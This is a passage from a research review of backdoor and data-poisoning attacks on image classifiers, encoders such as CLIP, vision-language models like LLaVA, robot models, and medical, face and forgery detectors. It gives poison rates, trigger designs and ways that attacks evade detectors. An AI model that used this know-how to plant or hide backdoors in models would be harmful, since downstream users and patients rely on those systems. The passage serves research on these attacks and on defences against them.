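The face network lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy, though Yao and colleagues call the accuracy comparable. The attacker also had less freedom in choosing a trigger than in BadNets, where almost any patch works. On traffic signs, each of 100 randomly generated patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time.

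The attacker can prepare for several possible targets at once. Yao and colleagues planted backdoors for up to nine politicians, any of whom a user might later add to a face recognition system. The success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets and fell to 60% with nine.

Neural Cleanse can't search the published network for this kind of backdoor, because that network doesn't have the target class yet. When Yao and colleagues ran it on the finished network, the pattern it found differed greatly from the real trigger.

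### Copying the features of one picture

Many pretrained encoders have no classes at all. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, attack them with a reference image, such as a photograph of a truck from the internet. Let f be the clean encoder, f′ the backdoored copy, r the reference image and sim the cosine similarity between two feature vectors. The attacker fine-tunes f′ on unlabelled images x to maximise

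sim(f′(T(x)), f′(r)) + λ₁ sim(f′(r), f(r)) + λ₂ sim(f′(x), f(x))

averaged over the images. Each part has a separate purpose:

- sim(f′(T(x)), f′(r)) makes triggered images look like the truck to the encoder.
- sim(f′(r), f(r)) keeps the truck's own features where they were, so a classifier is likely to recognise it.
- sim(f′(x), f(x)) preserves the features of clean images.

In one test, leaving out the last part cut clean accuracy from 76% to 50%. It also cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 9.1%, because the classifier no longer recognised the truck.

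Jia and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on unlabelled images of everyday objects, planted the backdoor, and trained small classifiers on the resulting features. The trigger was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels, about a tenth of the image. The attack succeeded 95.0 to 99.7% of the time on other objects, traffic signs and house numbers. These rates include test images from the target class. With clean encoders, the same trigger succeeded 2 to 46% of the time, with the highest rates on house numbers. This baseline accounts for some of the success on house numbers but very little on traffic signs.

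The same method worked on an encoder published by Google and on the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. The attack's success rate was at least 98.9% in every test.

The attack depends on the user's classifier recognising the reference image. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks, one at a time, and got success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The classifier had misclassified the trucks in the two photographs that failed, so the trigger led to the wrong class. Using all three photographs together gave a rate of 99.2%, so an attacker can guard against a misclassified reference image by collecting a few more pictures.

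### Poisoned captions

CLIP can also pick up a backdoor from its training data. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture's features are similar to those of its caption and different from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose features are closest to the picture's.

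Carlini and Terzis added a small patch to various pictures and gave them captions that mentioned the target class. When they poisoned 300 of the 3 million training pictures (0.01%), the attack on zero-shot classifiers succeeded about half the time. Pairs of pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary pictures.

The attacker needs many different captions. If every poisoned picture had the same caption, training could match the pairs by changing only the caption's features. With varied captions, it is simpler to change how the image encoder responds to the patch.

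With fewer than 300 poisoned images, the attack worked better when the patch was always in the same corner. With more, placing it at random worked much better, and the trigger then worked anywhere in a test image. Larger encoders were easier to attack. One with a million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

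A backdoored encoder doesn't affect every classifier built on it equally. Carlini and Terzis found that the attack could work on a zero-shot classifier but fail on a linear classifier trained on the same encoder's features. They did not determine why, but one possible reason is that the linear classifier learns to give little weight to the features the patch changes.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) contrasts the 0.01% of training data that must be poisoned to backdoor CLIP with the 1 to 10% that attacks on labelled data generally require. This comparison makes CLIP look more fragile than the evidence supports, because the percentage is low mainly because CLIP's training set is so large. Carlini and Terzis used four times as many poisoned images against CLIP as Turner and colleagues needed for a patch on CIFAR-10. The low percentage still makes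 the poisoned images harder to find, and the 2025 paper shows that detectors designed for labelled data can fail on CLIP.

The later attack BadCLIP optimises the trigger for the encoder instead of using an arbitrary patch. In tests by Huang and colleagues on ImageNet, it succeeded 99.61% of the time with a convolutional image encoder and 99.99% with a transformer. Its successor, *BadCLIP++* (2026), reports near-perfect success with 0.3% of the data poisoned. The newer attacks are more reliable, but they haven't been shown to need less poisoned data, since 0.3% is 30 times the share used in the earlier CLIP attack.

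### Models that describe what they see

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures by passing an image encoder's output to a language model. Developers often leave the encoder unchanged. LLaVA's CLIP encoder, for example, stays fixed throughout training. A backdoor in such an encoder doesn't have to survive retraining, but it has to control many more numbers than a backdoor aimed at a classifier. A classifier may use a summary of about 500 numbers, while a language model receives more than 40,000.

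Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, found that poisoned captions don't give this much control. They implanted BadCLIP and the attack by Carlini and Terzis in two CLIP encoders, then compared the features of triggered images with those of a target picture. The average similarity rose by at most 0.033, from 0.232 to 0.265. Poisoning can link the trigger to a word without reproducing the details of any particular picture.

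BadVision changes the encoder directly. The attacker first searches for a faint pattern that moves the clean encoder's features towards those of the target picture. The pattern changes no colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255. The attacker then fine-tunes the encoder to complete the match, much as in BadEncoder. Because the pattern already has part of the desired effect, the encoder's weights need to change less, which helps preserve its normal behaviour. The attacker needs only 5,000 unlabelled images.

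Liu and Zhang used a picture of a cat on a carpet as the target and counted the attack as successful if the model's caption for a triggered image mentioned the target's main content. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on LLaVA and 98 to 99% of the time on MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder. With clean encoders, a similarly faint pattern succeeded 25% of the time on average across five datasets on LLaVA, but at most 3% of the time on MiniGPT-4. Part of the effect on LLaVA may therefore come from an ordinary adversarial pattern, though the backdoor makes the attack far more reliable.

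Across eight tests of captioning and question answering, the trigger reduced LLaVA's scores by 77.6% on average. Its accuracy remained nearly 35% on two sets of questions, largely because over a third of the questions had only two possible answers. It got 54% of those right, which is close to chance, and only 14.7% of the open-ended ones.

The same encoder also worked in a larger version of LLaVA, with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, where the backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time with no further work by the attacker. Liu and Zhang compared this with an attack that poisoned the data used to train the rest of the model. That attack had to be repeated for each version, and it succeeded 86.3% of the time on the smaller model and 65.7% on the larger one. A backdoor in one encoder can therefore reach many products if their developers all use that encoder.

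### When there is no target label

BadVision's target is a picture, so the attacker doesn't want one particular output. A user might ask what colour the cat is or whether the room is safe to enter, and each question has its own wrong answer. The success rate depends on what the tester counts. A caption that mentions a cat but is otherwise correct would count as a success, while the eight-test average also includes errors unrelated to the cat.

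Predicting a person's gaze raises a similar problem. The model receives a picture and an instruction such as "find the fork", and predicts where the person will look, in what order and for how long. Headsets can use such predictions to draw more detail where a person is looking. If every triggered image produced the same path, the repetition would be easy to spot. In *Follow My Eyes*, Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026) therefore made the attacker's path depend on the scene. They used a clean model to predict the path for finding a knife in each picture, and made that path the poisoned label for "find the fork". Another attack kept the correct path but added stops, so that the predicted search took longer.

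The delay attack succeeded up to 93.5% of the time with 540 poisoned examples, 2.5% of the training set. The misdirection attack reached 61%, which is how much less often Romero and colleagues found the predicted gaze ending on the requested object when the trigger was present. A gaze that misses the fork counts toward this figure whether or not it lands on the knife, so the 61% measures lost accuracy, as do the results for Swedish signs.

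In a robot, a backdoor can have physical consequences. A vision-language-action model turns a camera image and an instruction into movements, such as a set of joint angles. An attacker can add a trigger to some of the fine-tuning images and replace the correct movements with unsafe ones. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish backdoors that make a robot misperceive its surroundings, plan badly or act harmfully. An error in perception can also spread to later stages, which might correct it or make it worse, so an attack's success rate at making the robot misread images would not show how often the robot does something dangerous.

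Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, found that early layers of backdoored robot models attended to much the same regions with and without the trigger. In deeper layers, attention shifted from the task's objects to the trigger. Their defence looks for tokens with both unusual features and unusually high attention, hides the matching parts of the image, and uses another network to fill them in before the robot acts. This avoids retraining a model with billions of parameters, but it assumes that the trigger occupies particular regions. A faint pattern over the whole picture, like BadVision's, might leave too little clean image to rebuild from.

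### When does fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

In these experiments, the attack's success depends most on which layers the user retrains. Yao and colleagues planted a backdoor at layer 14 of a 16-layer face recognition network. If the user retrained only layers after layer 14, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. If the user also retrained any earlier layer, the success rate fell to zero. The argument with g and h explains this drop, because its guarantee holds only while h stays fixed.

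A user doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, so the safest response is to retrain every layer. This takes a lot of clean data, which people who reuse a pretrained network often lack. In the same face recognition test, accuracy fell as the user retrained more layers with the same amount of data. Yao and colleagues suggest estimating the earliest layer at which an attack is practical and retraining from there. Their attack became much weaker when they planted it at an earlier layer, but they expect an attacker with more data and computing power could do better.

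Even retraining every layer doesn't always remove a backdoor, as the *TARE* experiments with the BadNets patch showed. Romero and colleagues tried fine-tuning and four other defences on their gaze model. Fine-pruning removed the backdoor but made the model too inaccurate to use, and the defences that kept the model usable left attack success rates above 40%.

A short calculation shows what full retraining depends on. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on clean images and g_b the gradient of the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. A small training step of size η on clean images changes the backdoor loss by about

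−η (g_c · g_b)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, this is positive and the backdoor gets weaker. If they are at right angles, clean training barely affects the backdoor, and if they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens it. A trigger that relies on neurons that clean images barely activate is close to the right-angle case, and fine-pruning addresses this weakness of clean training.

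*BadCLIP++* designs a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. The attack pulls triggered images into a tight group near the target class and limits changes to weights that matter for normal use. The paper proves that, for this attack, clean fine-tuning and backdoor training push the weights in similar directions, and it derives a limit on how far fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor. It also reports that the attack held up against 19 defences. The proof concerns a backdoor designed to last, so it doesn't imply that the backdoor from a few hundred poisoned captions would survive equally well.

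A large difference between the original task and the new one doesn't reliably protect the user. Yao and colleagues retrained a face-recognition network on iris images, then attacked a user who adapted it to recognise the irises of different people, with 100% success. BadEncoder carried a backdoor from an encoder trained on photographs of objects to a traffic-sign classifier, using one picture of the target sign. In both cases, the attacker had guessed the new task. The tasks in the Swedish-sign experiment were much more similar, but the attacker had less control because nothing tied the trigger to a Swedish class.

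The images the attacker uses to plant the backdoor matter somewhat more. When Jia and colleagues used photographs of food instead of images like those in the encoder's training set, the attack's success rate on house numbers fell from about 98% to 85%, though on other objects it stayed above 98%. None of these experiments varied the distance between tasks while keeping the retrained layers and the amount of clean data the same, so the separate effect of distance is still unknown.

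### Checking an encoder without knowing its classes

An encoder has no class labels, so defenders have to look for unusual behaviour in its features. DECREE, a 2023 detector, searches for a small pattern that gives many different images nearly the same features. In tests by Liu and Zhang, it caught encoders with the BadEncoder backdoor but missed those with BadVision. BadVision's training process repeatedly searches for patterns other than its trigger that make features similar in this way, and trains the encoder to respond to them as a clean one would.

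BackdoorIDS, the 2026 method from Huang and colleagues, checks each incoming image instead. It divides the image into 256 squares and hides them one by one in random order, recording the encoder's features at each step. The features of a clean image should change gradually. Those of a triggered image should stay almost the same until enough of the trigger is hidden to stop it working, then jump.

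To detect the jump, the method measures the average distance between the features of the first five versions, multiplies it by a constant s (usually 50 for large encoders), and uses the result as the radius for grouping all the versions. It flags any image whose versions form more than one group. Suppose the first five versions of a triggered image are 0.0002 apart on average. With s = 50, the radius is 0.01, so a later jump of 0.3 starts a new group. For a clean image with an average distance of 0.004, the radius is 0.2, and gradual changes stay in one group.

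The table's results are percentages, except for the clean performance on BadVision, which is a caption-quality score. A flagged clean image counts as an error. Drupe is a variant of BadEncoder that makes the features of triggered images harder to tell from those of clean ones.

| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Attack success with the defence | Clean performance before | Clean performance after |
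|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8 | 17.4 | 4.5 | 79.1 | 65.7 |
| Drupe | 82.8 | 19.2 | 7.6 | 75.0 | 56.0 |
| BadCLIP, convolutional | 93.1 | 28.4 | 6.9 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| BadCLIP, transformer | 95.8 | 25.8 | 4.1 | 61.4 | 46.9 |
| BadVision | 97.0 | 23.8 | 3.0 | 85.3 | 68.7 |

The method catches most triggered images, including BadVision's, of which an older detector called DeDe caught only 7%. But it also rejects roughly a fifth to a quarter of ordinary images. In these tests, 5% of the images carried a trigger, or 500 in every 10,000. With the BadCLIP transformer, the method would catch about 479 of those 500 but also flag about 2,450 clean images, so only one alarm in six would be correct. Almost every alarm would be false in a system that rarely receives triggered images.

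Raising s reduces false alarms quickly at first, and Huang and colleagues found that doing so loses only a few detections. Image quality is harder to control, and the detector stopped working when they compressed images for the BadCLIP transformer to a JPEG quality below 40. Checking an image for LLaVA added 3.2 seconds to the 9.9 seconds the model needed to respond.

An attacker who trains the encoder might also prepare for this test, as BadVision did for DECREE. For example, they could train the encoder on partly hidden triggers so that the features move gradually from the target back to the real content of the image.

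## Do the results hold for medical, face, traffic-sign and forgery classifiers?

Specialised classifiers often have fewer classes than CIFAR-10, very uneven class sizes or images that look much alike. Any of these could make a trigger easier or harder to learn, and the best way to test this is to run the same attack on specialised and general image datasets. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) came close to this with a BadNets patch on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10.

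The X-rays came from PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 training images of 28 by 28 pixels in two classes, normal and pneumonia. Tamang put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels near the bottom right corner of some pneumonia images and labelled them "normal". On CIFAR-10, images with the same square got the label "airplane". For each setting, Tamang trained a small residual network five times, with ten passes through the data and no augmentation. The poison rate is a share of the whole training set, and the last four columns are percentages:

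| Data and poison rate | Poisoned images | Poison in the target class | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Poison caught by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 47 | 3.7 | 98.9 | 86.9 | 99.6 |
| X-rays, 5% | 235 | 16.2 | 99.9 | 86.2 | 99.8 |
| X-rays, 10% | 471 | 28.0 | 100 | 75.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 500 | 9.1 | 91.7 | 76.8 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 2,500 | 33.3 | 96.5 | 76.2 | 96.0 |
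| CIFAR-10, 10% | 5,000 | 50.0 | 97.2 | 76.2 | 0 |

The patch worked slightly better on the X-rays than on CIFAR-10, even though the same poisoning rate meant about a tenth as many poisoned images. With 47 poisoned X-rays and ten training passes, the trigger appeared only about 470 times during training, compared with about 7,500 times when Turner and colleagues planted a patch with 75 images. Without poison, the success rate was 2.9% on the X-rays and 3.9% on CIFAR-10, so ordinary errors explain very little of the patch's success.

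The comparison can't show which property of the X-ray dataset made the difference. The images are grey and similarly framed, there are only two classes, and the network had far fewer clean images to learn from.

Clean accuracy on the X-rays was 86.6% without poison and averaged 75.6% at the highest poisoning rate. Most of the drop came from one of the five runs, which scored 46.8%, worse than always answering "pneumonia". The other four runs averaged 82.8%. Tamang doesn't know why the one run went wrong.

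### Why the detectors failed on CIFAR-10 only

If poisoned images make up a fraction p of the training set and clean images of the target class make up a fraction q, then p / (p + q) of the images with the target label are poisoned. Normal X-rays are about a quarter of PneumoniaMNIST, while each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of its dataset, so the same poison rate contaminates the CIFAR-10 class much more heavily.

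The table probably shows zero because Tamang's version of activation clustering flags the smaller of the two groups in a class only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. If half the class is poisoned, neither group is small enough. Tamang confirmed that the method flagged no images in that setting, but didn't check whether the two groups matched the clean and poisoned images.

Spectral signatures also did barely better than chance there. Tamang doesn't explain why, but the cause may be how the method is calculated. When half the class is poison, the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both are equally far from it. If so, the detectors did better on X-rays because of the class sizes, and an attacker could defeat them on a medical dataset whose target class is smaller.

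### Full training sets and handfuls of images

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, compared four triggers on ISIC-2019, a set of 25,331 skin lesion images in eight diagnostic classes. They poisoned 10% of the training set, with actinic keratosis as the target label, and trained a ResNet-50. Three triggers were a 6-by-6-pixel white patch, a picture blended in at a ratio of 0.15, and the warp from *WaNet*. The fourth, their own, mixes in the low-frequency amplitudes of another picture, much as *FreqDoor* later did.

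All four attacks worked more than 99% of the time. Clean accuracy was 86.2% without poison and between 85.3% and 86.1% with it. But poisoning 10% of the images is a lot for this dataset, where an average class has only 12.5% of them. The target class, actinic keratosis, is one of the rarer diagnoses, so it probably contained more poisoned images than real ones. Overall accuracy would barely change even if the network became much worse at such a small class.

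Hospitals often have far less data. Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, adapted models pretrained on medical images and text, using only 32 images per class. In a set of tissue images called Kather, which has nine classes, the attacker poisoned 8 of the 288 images. Hanif and colleagues describe this as a 5% rate, though 8 out of 288 is 2.8%. The table compares attack success after they fine-tuned two whole models, PLIP and QuiltNet, with the results from Feng and colleagues, in per cent:

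| Trigger | Skin lesions, full training set | Tissue, 288 images, PLIP | Tissue, 288 images, QuiltNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.85 | 89.3 | 83.9 |
| Blended picture | 99.92 | not tested | not tested |
| Warp | 99.35 | 39.4 | 33.3 |
| Mixed amplitudes | 99.53 | 36.7 | 40.4 |

Hanif and colleagues used each class in turn as the target and averaged the results. Every image gets exactly one label, so a trigger with no effect would score about one in nine, or 11%. The warp and the mixed amplitudes scored higher than that, but much lower than the patch. Subtle changes may need more examples. The two teams also used different networks, images and patch sizes. Hanif and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning a large network on so few images makes it overfit.

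### When only the prompt changes

Prompt learning adapts these models with less computation. It leaves the image and text encoders unchanged and adjusts only a few numbers that enter the text encoder with each class name. The attacker therefore depends on how the trigger changes the existing image features, much as with VGG-Face.

That response varied greatly between models. On three sets of chest X-rays, the patch succeeded 28 to 51% of the time with MedCLIP and 94 to 100% with BioMedCLIP. MedCLIP was pretrained on chest X-rays, while BioMedCLIP was pretrained on a much broader collection of medical pictures and captions. Perhaps this left MedCLIP less sensitive to a patch unrelated to the lungs, but nobody has tested that explanation.

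BAPLe, Hanif and colleagues' attack, adjusts the trigger as well as the prompt. It adds a patch and a learned noise pattern of at most 8 levels to the image. This raised the success rate to at least 96.5% with both models on all three sets. Clean accuracy mostly held up, but MedCLIP's fell from 58.5% to 47.2% on one set.

The attacker designs this noise for an unmodified encoder, so it may work partly as an ordinary adversarial pattern. Adding the noise to images while using a clean prompt would show how much of its effect comes from this.

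Prompts are small files, so people can share them easily. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) applied the prompt and noise learned on one medical model, unchanged, to another. Whether the backdoor carried over depended on the dataset, and a transfer that worked in one direction didn't always work in reverse.

Training a new prompt on a few clean images and pushing it away from the suspect prompt weakened the backdoor more consistently than blurring or compressing the images. This repair is possible only because the encoders themselves are clean, since changing the prompt alone can't fix a backdoored encoder.

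### Several diseases in one image

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so a multi-label classifier gives each disease its own probability. Raising one probability doesn't automatically lower the others, so an attacker who wants to replace a diagnosis has to add the false disease and also suppress the real ones.

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) tested a backdoor attack on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, using 112,120 X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. They put small black squares on 40% of the training images and labelled those images with only the target disease. They counted an attack as successful if the network gave the target disease a probability above a set threshold on an image that didn't show that disease.

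With a 3-by-3-pixel square as the trigger, the best success rate in any training epoch was 99.9% at a threshold of 60%. The control without the trigger reached 57.4% by the same measure, so that threshold is too easy to cross. At a threshold of 90%, the best rates were 99.8% with the trigger and 26.8% without it, which is better evidence of a backdoor. In the worst epoch, the success rate with the trigger was only 67.4% at this threshold, so the result also depended on when training stopped.

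Nwadike and colleagues tested whether the trigger also hid the patients' real diagnoses. They used the AUROC, a score that is 1 if the model ranks every disease that is present above every one that is absent, and about 0.5 if it guesses. Measured against the real diagnoses, the score reached 0.85 on clean images but was between 0.54 and 0.70 on triggered ones. The trigger therefore hid much of the real information as well as adding the false disease. An ordinary attack success rate would not show this, because it measures only predictions of the target disease.

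The attack also worked when the square appeared at random places in the image, with a success rate of at least 96.3% in every pass at the 60% threshold. But 40% of the images were poisoned, about 45,000 if that share applied to the whole collection, so the result doesn't show what a contributor with a few dozen images could do.

### Patterns that are already in medical images

In theory, triggers work best where clean images vary least, such as the dark corners of MNIST images. Standard framing should therefore help an attacker, because the same spot looks similar in every image. Medical images can be an exception, because many contain black borders, written text or coloured marks from the equipment.

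*StealthMark* (2026) uses backdoors to prove who owns a medical model. Its models outline structures in images instead of classifying them. It measured how often clean images set off the trigger by accident, and with a black edge as the trigger, the rate was above 40%. An attacker who chose this trigger would visibly damage the model's normal performance.

Small corner patches can still work on some medical image datasets. *Birds look like cars* (2025) tested four triggers, placed in random corners, on images of skin lesions and bone X-rays. It used PIP-Net, a network that bases its decisions on image parts it has learned to treat as typical. Adding a trigger changed about 85% of predictions. This measure counts any change as a success, including mistakes caused by the patch covering part of the image.

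### Common and rare classes

Healthy patients often greatly outnumber sick ones in medical data. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of imbalance in *RPP*, using general image sets. In their most extreme version of MNIST, one digit had about 6,000 training images and the other nine had about 30 each. They put a patch on 18 images of the rare digits and relabelled them as the common digit, and the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

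These 18 images were 0.3% of the reduced set. The same share of the full, balanced set is about 180 images, yet the success rate there was lower. A network trained on so few examples of a digit may already tend to predict the common class, so the trigger has less evidence to overcome. Some of the successes may therefore be mistakes the network would have made without the trigger.

Imbalance also weakened detection. Activation clustering caught 61.8% of the poisoned images when the common class was twice as large as each of the others, but only 0.1% when it was 200 times as large. If the same holds for medical images, the easiest backdoor to plant and hide would be one that makes the classifier label sick patients as healthy. Lin and colleagues didn't test medical images, and most patients in PneumoniaMNIST are sick.

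Attackers face different problems when the target class is rare. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) points out that poisoned images can then outnumber the clean ones in that class. A clean-label attacker can't cause this imbalance, but may have very few images to poison.

*Wicked Oddities* (2024) measured the effect on traffic signs. It added the sinusoid to 10% of the target class, for four classes of different sizes:

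| Images in the target class | Poisoned images | Success with random images, % | Success with selected images, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| 900 | 90 | 43.9 | 44.7 |
| 300 | 30 | 1.7 | 24.4 |
| 150 | 15 | 16.3 | 27.8 |

Using a pretrained network to choose which images to poison helped the attacker most with the two smaller classes. The smallest class was easier to attack than the one with 300 images, so class size can't be the only factor. The signs also differ, and in the original sinusoid experiments some were much easier targets than others.

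When Yang and colleagues poisoned the same share of a CIFAR-10 class with the sinusoid, the attack succeeded 92.5% of the time. That share was 500 images, more than three times as many as the same share of the largest traffic-sign class. The smaller number of poisoned images may explain the weaker result on traffic signs, but the wave may also be harder to distinguish from the shading on photographed signs. Nobody has separated these explanations by poisoning the same number of images in both datasets.

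### Road signs outdoors

A Post-it note on a stop sign works as a trigger, but someone has to walk up to the sign to attach and later remove it. *LaserGuider* (2024) argues that this exposes the attacker, and instead projects laser light from a distance. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink, which the attacker applies in advance and lights up with an ultraviolet lamp on a drone. The drone has to hover near the sign for only a few seconds.

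*FIGhost* found that the trigger fails when the traffic sign is far from the car, because the sign is too small in the picture for the model to read accurately. The attack starts to work as the car gets closer.

A trigger on a traffic sign loses detail as the sign gets farther from the camera. Suppose a mark is a tenth as wide as the sign. It is 15 pixels wide when the sign is 150 pixels wide in the camera's picture, but only 2 when the sign is 20 pixels wide. Enlarging the distant sign before classifying it doesn't bring back the lost detail. A fine wave across the sign would disappear sooner than a solid patch.

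An attack that fails at a distance can still cause harm, because the car only has to misread the sign at the moment it acts on it. But failure at a distance means we can't infer how often a car would make the wrong decision from a success rate on cropped, close-up photographs. If the car combines its readings from many frames, several correct readings from further away could also outweigh the wrong ones.

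The position of the mark is also a compromise. *FIGhost* advises against putting it in the centre of the sign, where it would attract attention and make the sign hard for people to read.

### Faces the network has never seen

Chen and colleagues treated face recognition as classification, with one class per person. Modern systems work differently, because they have to recognise people who weren't in the training data. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on such systems in *SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*. The systems process a picture in five steps:

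1. A detector finds the face and marks points such as the eyes.
2. Software crops the face and uses those points to straighten it.
3. An antispoofing network checks that the camera sees a live person and not a printed photograph or a screen.
4. An extractor turns the face into a list of 512 numbers.
5. The system compares these numbers with the ones it stored when each person enrolled.

A trigger can be distorted as it passes between the stages of a face recognition system. The detector takes a 640 by 640 pixel picture, the antispoofing network a 224 by 224 face, and the extractor a 112 by 112 face. A patch 20 pixels wide on the larger face is only about 10 pixels wide on the smaller one, and straightening the face can also rotate the patch. If the trigger is a sinusoid, a tighter crop leaves fewer waves in the picture, which can matter because networks can learn to distinguish waves by their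 spacing.

The last step removes the target label. No output stands for a particular employee, so the attacker has to make two faces match. In the main version of the attack, an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger. The backdoored extractor gives similar numbers to every face with that trigger, so anyone who wears it later can pass as the accomplice. Le Roux and colleagues found that poisoning the training data was enough to plant this backdoor, whereas an earlier attack on this type of extractor also required control of the training loss.

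Tests of 20 combinations of networks and 15 attacks, including the patch, the glasses and the sinusoid, showed that one backdoored network can be enough to compromise the whole system. The extractor isn't always the best target. For example, a backdoored detector can mark the eyes and mouth at positions rotated by 30 degrees, so the next step rotates the face before passing it to the other networks.

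Because the attack needs an accomplice, the owner can defend against visible triggers simply by making people remove glasses, masks and stickers when they enrol. A "master face" backdoor would avoid this by matching many people who enrolled normally, but Le Roux and colleagues found that such attacks are limited on this type of extractor.

### What happens to worn triggers

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, point out that earlier experiments on face backdoors used identical triggers in training and testing. A person can't put on glasses in exactly the same way each time. Chen and colleagues' real photographs were a small exception, and the results varied widely among the five people photographed.

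Wenger and colleagues tested seven physical objects as triggers, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. They concluded that physical objects can work as triggers under real conditions. Four defences designed for digital patterns failed because physical objects broke the assumptions behind them.

*Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) prepares the backdoor for natural variation by changing the poisoned photographs before each round of training to imitate physical conditions. This resembles the random mirroring and shrinking that made the BadNets patch work on printed photographs. An attacker who only contributes data can't change images between rounds, but could submit several altered copies of each one.

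Hiding a trigger is harder on faces than on most other images. *MakeupAttack* (2024) argues that people notice even slight changes to a face. It therefore uses a style of makeup as the trigger, so that people who notice the change can take it for ordinary makeup.

Defenders can also exploit the limited range of things people wear. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* describes a way to find which accessory, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, triggers a backdoored network. The method's top five guesses included the correct accessory 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search. It only helps if the trigger is an ordinary object on the defender's list of candidates.

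### Forged faces

A forgery detector classifies faces as real or fake, and the attacker wants it to classify fake faces that carry the trigger as real. *Real is not True* (2024) defines two kinds of poisoning: a dirty-label attacker adds the trigger to fake faces and labels them real, while a clean-label attacker adds it only to real faces.

For deepfakes, whether the poison is clean-label or dirty-label makes little difference to whether a person would spot it. *Where the Devil Hides* (2025) points out that people can hardly tell when a good deepfake has the wrong label, so a relabelled deepfake looks like clean-label poison to a human reviewer. The attacker can therefore often use the easier dirty-label method without the risk of detection that led Turner and colleagues to look for an alternative.

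A forgery detector may recognise fakes by the faint high-frequency traces that image generators can leave. A finely spaced trigger such as a checkerboard also adds high frequencies, so it could make a face look more fake to the detector before the detector has learned anything about the trigger. A trigger that smooths the image could make the face look more real.

We can add this to the simplified sum for clean-label attacks. Let e be the evidence in an image that a face is real, u the trigger's effect on a detector without a backdoor, and w the amount that training on poisoned images adds. The detector answers "real" if

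e + u + w > 0

Suppose a fake face has e = −6. If the trigger looks like a forgery trace and has u = −2, w must be above 8. If the trigger hides such traces and has u = 4, w only has to be above 2. In the second case, the trigger offsets most of e even without poisoning, so a researcher has to test the trigger on a clean detector to find out how much the backdoor contributes.

With correct labels, the attacker can teach the model the trigger only on real faces. If a real face has e = 5 and the trigger has u = −2, the sum is already positive, so training does little to increase w. A trigger with u = −7 would make the real face look fake and force w above 2, but a fake face with that trigger would need w above 13 to pass as real. Making the training images harder to classify helped with perturbed birds, but here the trigger also makes it harder for fake faces to pass as real.

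The variety of real face photographs probably adds to the difficulty. They come from many cameras, with different lighting and compression, so their fine detail varies a lot, which makes a faint trigger hard to distinguish. A detector may also learn to classify an image as real whenever it finds no trace of forgery. A trigger then could not imitate features of the target class, the way Narcissus does, because the detector relies on no particular feature of real faces.

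*Where the Devil Hides* also found clean-label poisoning more difficult, because the image's content already agrees with its label. Its trigger generator produces patterns that suppress the signs of forgery, so the detector more easily associates the trigger with "real". It tested both kinds of poisoning on four general networks and four deepfake detectors. *Poisoned Forgery Face* (2024) reports that a clean-label attack designed for forgery detectors did much better than earlier general attacks. This fits the argument that ordinary triggers are poorly suited to the task, but doesn't show whether high frequencies or the varied "real" class cause the problem.

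The trigger can also be a feature of the face itself. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) generates faces with an uncommon attribute and labels them real. It also generates matching faces without the attribute, which helps the network link the attribute to the label, much like the image pairs in BadNets. Such a trigger adds no separate pattern for a frequency filter to remove.

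Antispoofing networks, which decide whether a face is live or spoofed, have a similar weakness. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) makes its poisoned images with a technique developed to disguise people's identities. The resulting backdoor stops the network from detecting certain spoofing attacks. Le Roux and colleagues instead put ordinary triggers, such as a patch or a sinusoid, on spoofed faces and labelled the images "live".

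### Which triggers carry over?

The table pairs results on specialised and general images at similar poison rates for three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Specialised images | General images | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 1% of the whole set | 98.9% on chest X-rays | 91.7% on CIFAR-10 | number of images and classes |
| Warp, about 10% of training images | 99.35% on skin lesions | 99.55% on CIFAR-10 | network, training method and research team |
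| Sinusoid, correct labels, 10% of the target class | 1.7 to 48.1% on traffic signs | 92.5% on CIFAR-10 | number of poisoned images, network and research team |

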